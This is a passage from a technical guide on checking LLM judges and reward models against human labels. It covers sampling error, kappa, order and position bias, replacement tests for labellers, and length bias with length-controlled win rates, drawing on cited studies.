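If the team labels 110 of 200 outputs acceptable, 70 unacceptable and 20 borderline, the share of acceptable outputs in the sample is between 55% and 65%, depending on how many of the borderline ones count as acceptable. The company decides how to count them. It might fail borderline replies about refunds, where a misunderstanding costs money, and pass borderline replies about opening hours.

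### Hand labels against 5,000 automatic verdicts

A small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If p is the true share of acceptable outputs and n the number of labels, the estimate will fall within this margin of the truth about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a true share of 60%, p × (1 − p) is 0.24, and the margins are:

| Hand labels | Margin |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.6 points |
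| 100 | ±9.6 points |
| 200 | ±6.8 points |
| 400 | ±4.8 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The judge's score has a much smaller margin, ±1.3 points for 5,000 verdicts with 66% acceptances, but that margin accounts only for chance variation in which prompts ended up in the test set. The range, 64.7% to 67.3%, doesn't contain the true 60%.

To compare the two methods, we need a measure of error that includes both luck and a constant lean in one direction. The usual one is the mean squared error, which is the square of the lean plus the variance due to sampling. For hand labels the lean is zero and the variance is 0.24 / n. For the judge the lean is 0.06, and its square is 0.0036. Ignoring the judge's small sampling variance, the two are equal when

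0.24 / n = 0.0036, so n = 66.7

About 67 hand labels are therefore as accurate as 5,000 verdicts from this judge. (Counting the judge's sampling variance of 0.000045 lowers the figure to 66.) The result depends strongly on the size of the lean:

| Judge reports, when the truth is 60% | Hand labels with the same overall error |
|---|---|
| 66% | 66 |
| 64% | 146 |
| 62% | 537 |
| 61% | 1,626 |

A judge with a bias of one point gives a more accurate estimate than 1,600 hand labels, which would cost almost $500. However, the team can't measure that bias without labelling some outputs by hand. With 200 labels, the estimate from the labels alone already has a typical error of 3.5 points, compared with 6 for the judge. The judge is still useful because it can score all 20 checkpoints and identify individual bad replies, and because the team can use the hand labels to correct the judge's score.

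Detecting an improvement is harder than measuring one version. Suppose 50% of the old version's outputs and 60% of the new version's are acceptable. With 200 labels for each version, on different prompts, the margin of error on the difference is ±9.7 points, so a true gain of ten points is barely distinguishable from none.

Labelling both versions' answers to the same 200 prompts reduces the margin of error, because a hard prompt then affects both versions equally. If the new version fixes 20% of the replies and spoils 10%, the margin shrinks to ±7.5 points. Even then, detecting a three-point gain would take more than 1,200 prompts, which is why teams want an automatic evaluator.

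### What 200 labels show about the judge

The next step is to sort the labelled outputs by the two verdicts. With the judge from the running example, a typical sample of 200 looks like this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| People reject | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

Agreement (82%) and kappa (0.62) are the same as for all 5,000 outputs, but neither shows the evaluator's lean toward acceptance, because both measures treat wrong acceptances and wrong rejections alike. The error counts do show it. With 24 wrong acceptances and 12 wrong rejections, the evaluator accepted 12 more of the 200 outputs than the hand labels did, a difference of six percentage points.

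Even with this sample, the judge's apparent lean could be due to chance. If the judge were equally likely to make either kind of error, 36 errors would still split at least this unevenly about 6.5% of the time. The margin is wider for specificity (70% ± 10 points) than for sensitivity (90% ± 5.4 points) because only 80 outputs in the sample were bad. A random sample from a better model would contain fewer bad outputs, so it would give a less precise estimate of how often the judge catches them.

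That ability is often the weak point. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 scored a model whose outputs were 90% acceptable, it would agree with people 89% of the time, but its kappa would be only 0.25. A team should therefore check the judge separately on the outputs that people rejected, even when overall agreement is high.

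### Benchmark rankings are a poor shortcut

Choosing a judge by its results on public benchmarks would save labour. Norman and colleagues provide the broadest test of this idea. They ran 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 judgments in all. They set the temperature to zero and turned off or limited built-in reasoning where they could.

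The rankings changed a great deal from one benchmark to another. These are five of the 21 judges, with kappa in brackets:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1st (0.511) | 2nd (0.841) | 1st (0.898) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2nd (0.489) | 1st (0.875) | 4th (0.879) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5th (0.465) | 20th (0.283) | 17th (0.769) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 17th (0.430) | 5th (0.715) | 10th (0.834) |
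| Qwen 3 8B | 18th (0.406) | 19th (0.289) | 21st (0.616) |

Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, and 11 of the 21 judges moved at least four places between some pair of benchmarks. Some of this movement occurred because the judges' MT-Bench scores were close together. All 21 had a kappa between 0.376 and 0.511, so Llama ranked 12 places above Minimax with a lead of only 0.035. On JudgeBench, Minimax led Llama by 0.432, which is too large a gap to be explained by rounding or chance.

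The bottom row matters most for anyone considering a small judge. Qwen 3 8B, the smallest judge in the study, was 0.105 behind the best judge at matching preferences and 0.586 behind at recognising correct answers. Switching off its reasoning may have reduced its accuracy on JudgeBench. Still, a small judge that does well on a preference benchmark may be unable to tell whether an answer gives the right refund period.

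### The gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, to chance agreement. Ties are a likelier cause, as mentioned earlier, and a short calculation shows how little chance contributes. By the researchers' account, the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) are about equally common, so chance agreement is about one third. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 would then give

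kappa = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

The reported kappa of 0.511 is 33.8 points below the raw agreement. With three equally common verdicts, chance agreement is about 33%, and correcting for it explains only about 7.5 of those points. Chance agreement would have to be 69% to explain the whole gap.

The remaining 26 points probably come from the ties, which the raw agreement figure excludes and kappa seems to include. With ties counted, a kappa of 0.511 implies raw agreement of about 67%. The best setup in *Judging the Judges*, by Soumik, has similar figures, with 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549.

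The JudgeBench results are similarly odd. Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 against 0.956) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875), which suggests that the two measures again cover different items.

Kappa is still worth reporting. The judges probably choose well between unequal answers but handle ties badly, and a reader who attributes the whole gap between kappa and raw agreement to chance will instead conclude that they mostly agree with people by luck. A team can avoid this confusion by computing both figures on the same outputs and stating how it counted ties.

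### Two checklists for auditing a judge

From these results, Norman and colleagues derive a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" with five steps:

1. Report kappa or a similar measure next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair in both orders and measure how far the judge favours one position.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero, with stored responses switched off, and measure how well the runs agree.
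4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If the runs agree almost perfectly (above 0.95), check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The fifth step guards against the common mistake of assuming that a consistent judge agrees with people. Qwen 3 8B repeated its own verdicts more consistently than any other judge on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992, but was among the worst at agreeing with people. The protocol's weakness is that a team could complete it on public data without labelling any of its own outputs. Because the rankings changed so much between benchmarks, labels from the team's own task are more useful than a second benchmark.

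In October 2026, Google published three recommendations for auditing LLM judges, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. One is to have the judge score the same output several times, since large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric. Another is to compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as kappa.

The third part is to use several judges. Google recommends using a separate evaluator for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. It also recommends having at least two different models judge the same output, and suggests that agreement between them can help teams notice when evaluations are getting worse without immediate human review.

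Disagreement between two judges is a good reason to read an output, but agreement is weak evidence that both are right, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kohli found that nine judges were worth about two independent votes. A team that labels only the disputed outputs will miss the errors that the judges share. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

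### Testing whether a judge can replace a labeller

Kappa has no natural pass mark. Calderon and colleagues propose one in their alternative annotator test, which checks whether the judge agrees with a group of people about as well as a member of that group does. The test needs at least three people to label the same outputs, usually 50 to 100 outputs.

The test compares one labeller, say Anna, and the judge with the other two labellers. On each output, whichever of Anna and the judge agrees with more of the other two gets a point, and if they tie, both do. Suppose each labeller is right 90% of the time, the judge from the running example is right 82% of the time, and all of them err independently. On 100 outputs, Anna and the judge will typically tie on 80, Anna will be closer on 13, and the judge will be closer on 7, so Anna scores 93% and the judge scores 87%.

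The judge can score lower than Anna and still win, because people cost more. The test adds 10 points to the judge's score if Anna is a crowdworker, 15 if she is a skilled labeller and 20 if she is an expert. A t-test then checks whether the adjusted score is higher than Anna's by more than chance would explain. Here the judge trails by 6 points before the adjustment, with a standard error of about 4.5. If Anna is an expert, the adjusted score is 14 points higher than hers, which is more than three standard errors, so the judge wins. If she is a crowdworker, the lead is only 4 points, which chance could easily produce, so the judge doesn't win.

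The test repeats this for every labeller, with a correction because running several tests makes a lucky win more likely. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the labellers. In this example, with the same labels, the judge would pass if the labellers were experts but fail if they were crowdworkers.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, no model passed on SummEval or MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time. When four examples with human labels were added to the prompt, two models passed on SummEval, including the cheap GPT-4o-mini. On the eight text datasets with fixed labels or grades, GPT-4o passed six with a plain prompt, while the two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral-7B, passed three and one. All of these models are now old, but the small ones resemble judges that teams still run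 on their own hardware.

Requiring the same people to label everything is awkward for crowdsourcing, where each worker may label only a few items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of outputs with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's verdict, and measures how much agreement within the groups changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth of its original level, so if agreement among the people is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, it may fall to 0.56 with the judge included. The judge passes if agreement stays above the limit in at least 95% of the draws.

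Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. The outcome depended mainly on the dataset, so a pass on someone else's task is weak evidence that a judge will work for customer service. About 100 outputs were often enough for the test. The researchers advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then hardly any shared judgment for the model to match.

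Both tests measure how often the judge disagrees with the labellers but not in which direction, so the running judge can pass as a substitute for an expert and still report 66% when the true figure is 60%. Three labels on each of 100 outputs also cost $90, more than single labels on 200 outputs and a second opinion on 50. A team that mainly wants a correct percentage should spend its money on labelling more outputs and use the replacement test only for a judge that will take over a person's job.

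## Testing whether the order of the answers changes the verdict

A team can find some of a judge's errors without hand labels by running each pairwise comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders. The order should not affect the verdict. If the judge picks the new version's answer when it comes first, but the old version's answer when the two are swapped, one of those verdicts is wrong unless the answers are equally good.

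### Running 100 pairs in both orders

Flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. Position bias measures whether those changes favor one place in the prompt:

position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

Suppose the customer-service team takes 100 prompts, pairs the old version's answer with the new version's, and has the judge compare each pair in both orders, with no ties allowed:

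| Pairs | New version shown first | New version shown second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Wins | Wins |
| 25 | Loses | Loses |
| 30 | Wins | Loses |
| 5 | Loses | Wins |
| New version's win rate | 70% | 45% |

The verdict changes on 35 of the 100 pairs, so the flip rate is 35%. On 30 of those pairs the judge picks whichever answer comes first in both orders, and on the other 5 it picks whichever comes second. The first answer wins 125 of the 200 verdicts, or 62.5% (60 from those 30 pairs and one from each of the 65 steady pairs). The position bias is 0.125, which is how far that share is above an even split.

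If the team had used only one order, it would have reported either a clear improvement or a decline, depending on the order, from the same judge and the same answers. Without ties, the gap between the two win rates is twice the position bias. Here the gap is 25 points. The protocol of Norman and colleagues limits position bias to 0.10, which allows a gap of 20 points, far too much for a judge that sees each pair in only one order.

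A judge can have a low position bias and still have a high flip rate. If the 35 flips had split 18 to 17, the position bias would be 0.005 and the win rate would be nearly the same in either order, but the verdict would still change with the order on 35 of the 100 pairs. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ±9 points for the flip rate and ±0.05 for the position bias, which is small enough to detect a serious bias but too large to distinguish a bias of 0.02 from zero.

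### Scoring the pairs that flip

The simplest remedy is to average the two win rates, which gives 57.5%. Zheng and colleagues instead counted a win only if the judge preferred a model's answer in both orders, and otherwise called the pair a tie. If ties are worth half a win, this gives the same result, 40 + 17.5 = 57.5 wins, because every flipped pair contributes one win and one loss, which average to half a win.

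Dropping the flipped pairs gives 40 / 65 = 61.5%, but this covers only the pairs where the judge preferred the same answer in both orders, which are probably the easier ones. The average is the better main figure to report, with the flip rate next to it.

None of these methods shows which answers people would prefer in the 35 flipped pairs. If people prefer the new answer in 25 of them, the true win rate is 65%, but if they prefer it in only 10, the rate is 50% and the new version is no better than the old one. Labelling those pairs by hand would show the true win rate and cost about $10 at the crowdworker rate used earlier.

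The team can also judge each pair once, in a random order, which takes half as many judge calls. The expected win rate is still 57.5%. With 100 pairs, 35 of them unstable, the random choice of order adds a standard error of about 3 points, but this falls to 0.4 points with 5,000 pairs and the same share unstable, so random ordering works well for large runs. The team can still estimate the position bias by counting how often the first answer wins, but it can't compute the flip rate or tell which verdicts depended on the order.

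Order bias would not reliably cancel when each version is compared with the same fixed opponent in the same order, as some teams hope, because the bias varies between systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured it with 12 systems, 24 prompts and four judges. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points between systems and a maximum of 25. That average is larger than the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons, which was 7.0 points. Only 15.9% of the audited papers that compared systems with a judge controlled the order.

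Allowing ties complicates the count, because a judge can prefer one answer in one order and declare a tie in the other. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found this often when four judges compared summaries of news articles. In one setup, GPT-5-mini reversed its preference on 27.1% of pairs when ties were not allowed. With a tie option, full reversals fell to 12.8%, but another 26.4% of pairs changed between a preference and a tie, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%. A team that allows ties should report the two kinds of change separately. Averaging the scores from both orders still works, with a win in one and a tie in the other counting as 0.75.

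### What researchers found in 2023

In an early test of order effects, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna won 51.3% of comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. With ChatGPT as the judge, it won 2.5% when first and 82.5% when second. Swapping the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 46.3% of the pairs and ChatGPT's on 82.5%, although the prompt included an instruction not to let the order affect the judgment.

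GPT-4 favored the first answer and ChatGPT the second, so no single correction would suit every judge. The size of the effect also depended on which models were compared. When Vicuna was compared with Alpaca-13B, a much weaker model, swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on only 5% of pairs. Verdicts changed more often when GPT-4 gave the two answers similar scores. This is a problem for fine-tuners, because two versions of one model usually give answers of similar quality.

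### Flip rates in 2026

Norman and colleagues ran the same kind of test on current judges. Here are eight of them, with repeatability measured by Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs:

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
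| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

The best judges show little position bias, but the small judge, Qwen 3 8B, had the most of all 21 and changed its verdict on more than a third of the JudgeBench pairs when the answers were swapped. Of the 17 judges with flip rates on both JudgeBench and MT-Bench, 13 flipped more often on JudgeBench, perhaps because a judge that can't tell which answer is correct falls back on position. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped less there than on MT-Bench.

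The flip rates are more trustworthy than the position-bias figures. Without ties, position bias can't exceed half the flip rate, but nine of the 17 judges exceed that limit on MT-Bench, including Qwen 3 8B. Ties are a likely cause, since MT-Bench allows them. If the calculation counts a tie as a loss for the first answer, a judge that favors neither position but declares ties 20% of the time gets a position bias of 0.1.

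*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) used a different prompt and found that the same Qwen model flipped on 37.3% of JudgeBench pairs and 17.3% of MT-Bench pairs, close to the figures in the table. It tested four judges of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with flip rates of 31% to 50% on JudgeBench and 17% to 38% on MT-Bench. The three Qwen models among them ran without their built-in reasoning, as Qwen 3 8B did for Norman and colleagues. A small judge that reasons first may do better, since *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that long reasoning nearly removes the effect of position in language models generally. It also found that the effect is worse in models below 32 billion parameters.

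Even on the JudgeBench pairs where swapping the answers did not change the verdict, the four small judges were right only 60% to 69% of the time. Filtering out the verdicts that flip therefore removes the uninformative ones but leaves many that are wrong in both orders.

### Why the favored position can change

Position bias depends on the combination of judge, prompt and task. Zarei and colleagues put the news article either before or after the two summaries. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 always chose whichever summary came first on 52% of pairs and whichever came second on 1%. With the article last, the figures were 7% and 26%.

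Position bias can also depend on the labels in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants, the share of pairs on which Claude-v1 always chose the first answer fell from 75% to 11%. The bias also varies by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of just 0.041 on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which order affected the model's verdict. The model favored the second summary in 794 of them and the first in one.

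A team therefore has to measure its judge's position bias with its own prompt and outputs rather than look it up in a published table. It also has to repeat the test after moving the customer's message or the reference reply within the prompt.

### Why a repeatable judge can still be biased

Qwen 3 8B had both the highest repeatability and the highest position bias on MT-Bench. This is possible because a repeat run shows the answers in the same order, so at temperature zero the judge repeats any preference for one position. A judge that always chose the first answer would have perfect repeatability and a flip rate of 100%.

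Shaik and colleagues tested repetition and answer order separately. They ran 100 pairs a second time in the same order, and none of the four judges changed a verdict. When they swapped the answers in those pairs, the judges changed between 19 and 47 verdicts. A team with a budget for two calls per pair should therefore use the second call to test the swapped order.

Some flips come from randomness. Minimax M2.7 flipped almost as often as Qwen on MT-Bench, but its position bias was low and its repeatability was only 0.888, so part of its flip rate probably reflects verdicts that would have changed even if the answers had stayed in the same order. Judging a sample of pairs twice in the same order shows how large that part is.

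Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, studied repeated verdicts more closely but on a small scale, with 29 questions and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge compared the same two answers to each question 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its majority verdict. Yagubyan calls this the flip rate, but it measures disagreement across repeated trials, not the effect of swapping the order of the answers. At temperature 0, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

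Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to small differences in how the provider's hardware runs the model. The order of the answers could also be a cause, because it was random in the trials. At temperature zero, the verdicts on one question were still split evenly, as they would be if the judge always chose the first answer.

The study also reports that GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favored "response A" on 21 of the 29 questions (72%), and treats this as a preference for the first answer. This is weak evidence of position bias, because GPT-4o-mini had written response A for every question and may have preferred its own writing. GPT-4.1-mini's majority verdict favored response A on 17 of 29, which could easily be chance. The paper's advice to take a majority of 10 or more votes helps with randomness, but it won't remove position bias if every vote uses the same order.

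### Evaluators that read one answer at a time

A standard reward model has no order effect because it scores each answer separately. Swapping the answers only changes the sign of the score difference r₁ − r₂.

However, some reward models read both answers in one prompt, and these can be as sensitive to order as any judge. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) contrasts a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model, which scores each answer separately, with PairRM, which compares two at a time. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a pairwise model called RRM-7B scored 75.8 on a test of instruction following with the answers in their original order and 29.6 with every pair reversed. A team can tell the two designs apart by checking whether the model takes one answer or two as input.

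A pointwise judge also avoids the problem because it grades each answer separately. Comparing two versions on one prompt takes two calls either way, one per answer for a pointwise judge or one per order for a pairwise judge. For 20 checkpoints, pointwise grading takes 20 calls per prompt, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 380.

Judging one answer at a time also seems to make a judge less easily distracted by style. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) took the losing answer in pairs from MT-Bench and made it more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its facts. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of those based on separate scores. A judge that gave every answer nearly the same score would also look robust on this test. But in another experiment, where two large judges had to recognize which answer followed formatting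 instructions, making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced their accuracy in pairwise comparison and barely affected it when they scored each answer separately.

But pointwise scoring can miss small differences. When Tripathi and colleagues gave four judges pairs of answers of equal quality, the judges' separate scores were identical for 85% to 93% of pairs, while the same judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Identical scores are correct when the answers are equal, but unhelpful when one is slightly better and both get a 4.

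Pointwise scores also depend more on the choice of judge than pairwise comparisons do. Anand estimated how reliably one judge could distinguish systems with unlimited prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With a general 0–5 rubric, the estimates ranged from 0.60 to 0.79 across four sets of prompts, or from 0.80 to 0.93 with only current judges. The estimate for pairwise comparison in both orders was 0.986, but it is based on only 11 systems.

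Order can also affect the verdict in a pointwise prompt. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the rubric changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. The team can test its own PASS/FAIL prompt by rearranging the three conditions for a pass, asking for "FAIL or PASS" instead of "PASS or FAIL", and counting how many of the 200 verdicts change.

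## Testing for a preference for long or well-formatted answers

Swapping the order of two answers cannot reveal a preference for length, because the longer answer is still longer in either position. This bias matters a lot to fine-tuners because fine-tuning often changes how much a model writes. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models to get higher scores from reward models. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 on one dataset, from 203 to 257 on another, and from 59 to 94 on a third. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that a model trained in a similar way wrote much longer answers and also used more headings, bold text and list items.

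Suppose the old and new versions of the customer-service model are equally good, but the new version's answer is longer on 90% of prompts. If the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the new version's win rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%. With 5,000 prompts, the margin of error is ±1.4 points, so the false gain would look real. If fine-tuning had made the answers shorter instead, the new version's win rate would have been below 50%.

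### A correlation with length is not yet a bias

When Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of news articles, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs with a clear winner. That share fell to 57% when the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. Length, or the content that came with it, had therefore decided many of the comparisons. The experiment can't show whether the judges preferred length itself or fuller coverage of the article, because shortening a summary also removes content.

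People also choose longer answers more often. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare two anonymous chatbots. After adjusting for which models wrote the answers, formatting and language, they found that an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which turns an even chance into 52%. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried more weight in people's ratings than any other measured feature, but less among people who often asked for shorter replies.

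A judge that matched people perfectly would therefore also pick the longer answer more than half the time. Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their quality justifies, so a team needs a test that holds quality constant to measure it.

### Padding answers and matching pairs by length

The most direct test for a length preference is to pad an answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a prompt for this, with which a model adds relevant but redundant phrases without adding information or changing the style. The padded answer is no better than the original, so a judge that prefers it is rewarding length.

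Soumik ran this test on five judges with 50 pairs of short and expanded answers. The score is the share of pairs in which the longer answer wins minus the share in which the shorter one wins, so zero means no preference. Llama 3.3 70B preferred longer answers most strongly (+0.44), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24). GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers (−0.12). With 50 pairs and no ties, chance alone can move the score by about 0.28, so only the results for Llama and Gemini Pro are clear. One flaw in the pairs is that 16 of the "expanded" answers were shorter than the originals. Soumik scored the pairs by actual length.

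A judge that always picked the shorter answer would pass a padding test that only checks for a preference for length. Soumik therefore also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they could recognize useful detail, even though some also rewarded filler.

The customer-service team could pad 100 of its old version's answers, check that the padding adds no facts, and have the judge compare each padded answer with its original in both orders. If the judge gives PASS or FAIL instead, the team should count how many failures become passes after padding. With a reward model, the team should measure the average change in score.

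Another test uses the real answers but only the pairs of similar length. *MeditronFO* (2026) applied it to fine-tuned medical models, comparing most of them with the models they started from. These are the win rates with Gemma-4-31B as the judge:

| Fine-tuned model | All questions | Answers within 20% of each other in length |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 89.1% | 85.8% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.3% | 74.0% |
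| Apertus-8B | 75.3% | 59.5% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 59.0% | 45.5% |

In the last two rows, a clear improvement shrinks or disappears when the comparison includes only answers of similar length. But similar lengths were rare, so these comparisons rest on between 6 and about 50 questions. Even with 50, the margin of error is about ±14 points. Prompts that get answers of similar length from both versions may also differ from the rest, so matching answers by length works best as a check on other methods.

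A team with hand-labelled pairs can also check whether the judge favors the longer answer in pairs that people called ties. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this with models that judge spoken answers, and all of them favored the longer one. This test doesn't require rewriting any answers, but ties made up only about 20% of that dataset, so 200 labelled pairs would supply perhaps 40 ties.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

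The best-known correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote equally long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed it after models had climbed the AlpacaEval leaderboard by writing more. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of a win = θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ

- θ is the judge's general preference for the model over the fixed opponent.
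- d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so an extra 100 words matters less when the gap is already large.
- φ is the strength of the length effect for this model.
- γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the opponent, estimated from all the models on the leaderboard, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects this model's chances.

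After fitting the regression, the researchers set d to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predicted chances of winning over all 805 instructions. If θ and the instruction term are zero, φ is 0.5, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, the log-odds of winning are 0.5 × tanh(1) = 0.38, which gives a 59% chance. Setting d to zero lowers the chance to 50%, so the answer's entire advantage came from its length.

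The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to game. Dubois and colleagues asked models to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible, and compared the results with their normal answers:

| Model and measure | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, raw win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
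| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. A gain that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is encouraging but not conclusive. The gain suggests that GPT-4 gave length more weight than people did, because removing a preference that people fully shared should have lowered the correlation.

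Length-controlled win rates can still be gamed to some extent. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Someone could also cut a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to their length. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, and the score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty that keeps φ small reduced the score to 12.2%.

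*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used the length control built into the benchmark Arena-Hard-v2 because one of its models wrote much longer answers than the others. A team comparing two versions of a model can fit the same regression without the instruction term, which needs results from many models. However, if the new version gives longer answers on nearly every prompt, few pairs will be near d = 0, and the estimate will depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

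### When length is part of quality

The main objection to length control is that it can remove real improvements. Suppose a customer asks whether a jacket can be returned. The old version says yes, and the new version also gives the deadline. The deadline makes the answer both longer and better, but the regression would attribute part of the new version's advantage to length and subtract it.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarizes conflicting research on the preference for long answers. One analysis found that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Another found that GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

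The length-controlled win rate measures something narrower than the raw one, so a team should report both. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend the same for their rankings. Adjusting for length, formatting and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured ability better.

If the two figures disagree, the team can use hand labels to resolve the disagreement. Suppose people prefer the longer answer on 116 of 200 pairs (58%) and the judge prefers it on 140 (70%). The 12-point difference is a better measure of the judge's bias than the 70%, because the labellers' 58% already includes credit for useful detail. The team can then read the pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer and people chose the shorter one.

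A team that knows how long its replies should be can avoid much of the problem by putting a word limit in both versions' instructions. It still has to count the words, because models often miss the limit. When Zarei and colleagues asked four large models for summaries of a given length, the first drafts came within 10% of that length only 7% to 60% of the time, depending on the model.

### What reward models learned about length

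Singhal and colleagues showed how much early reward models relied on length. They sampled eight answers to each question and correlated the reward models' scores with the answers' lengths. The average correlation was between 0.55 and 0.72 on their three datasets.

They then grouped the answers from before and after reinforcement learning into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores within each band. On WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. On the other two datasets, 27% and 53% of the gain remained within the bands.

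The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. Models trained this way beat the original model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained with the real reward models. The evaluator was a pool of prompted OpenAI models, which may also have favored longer answers, but that can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time.

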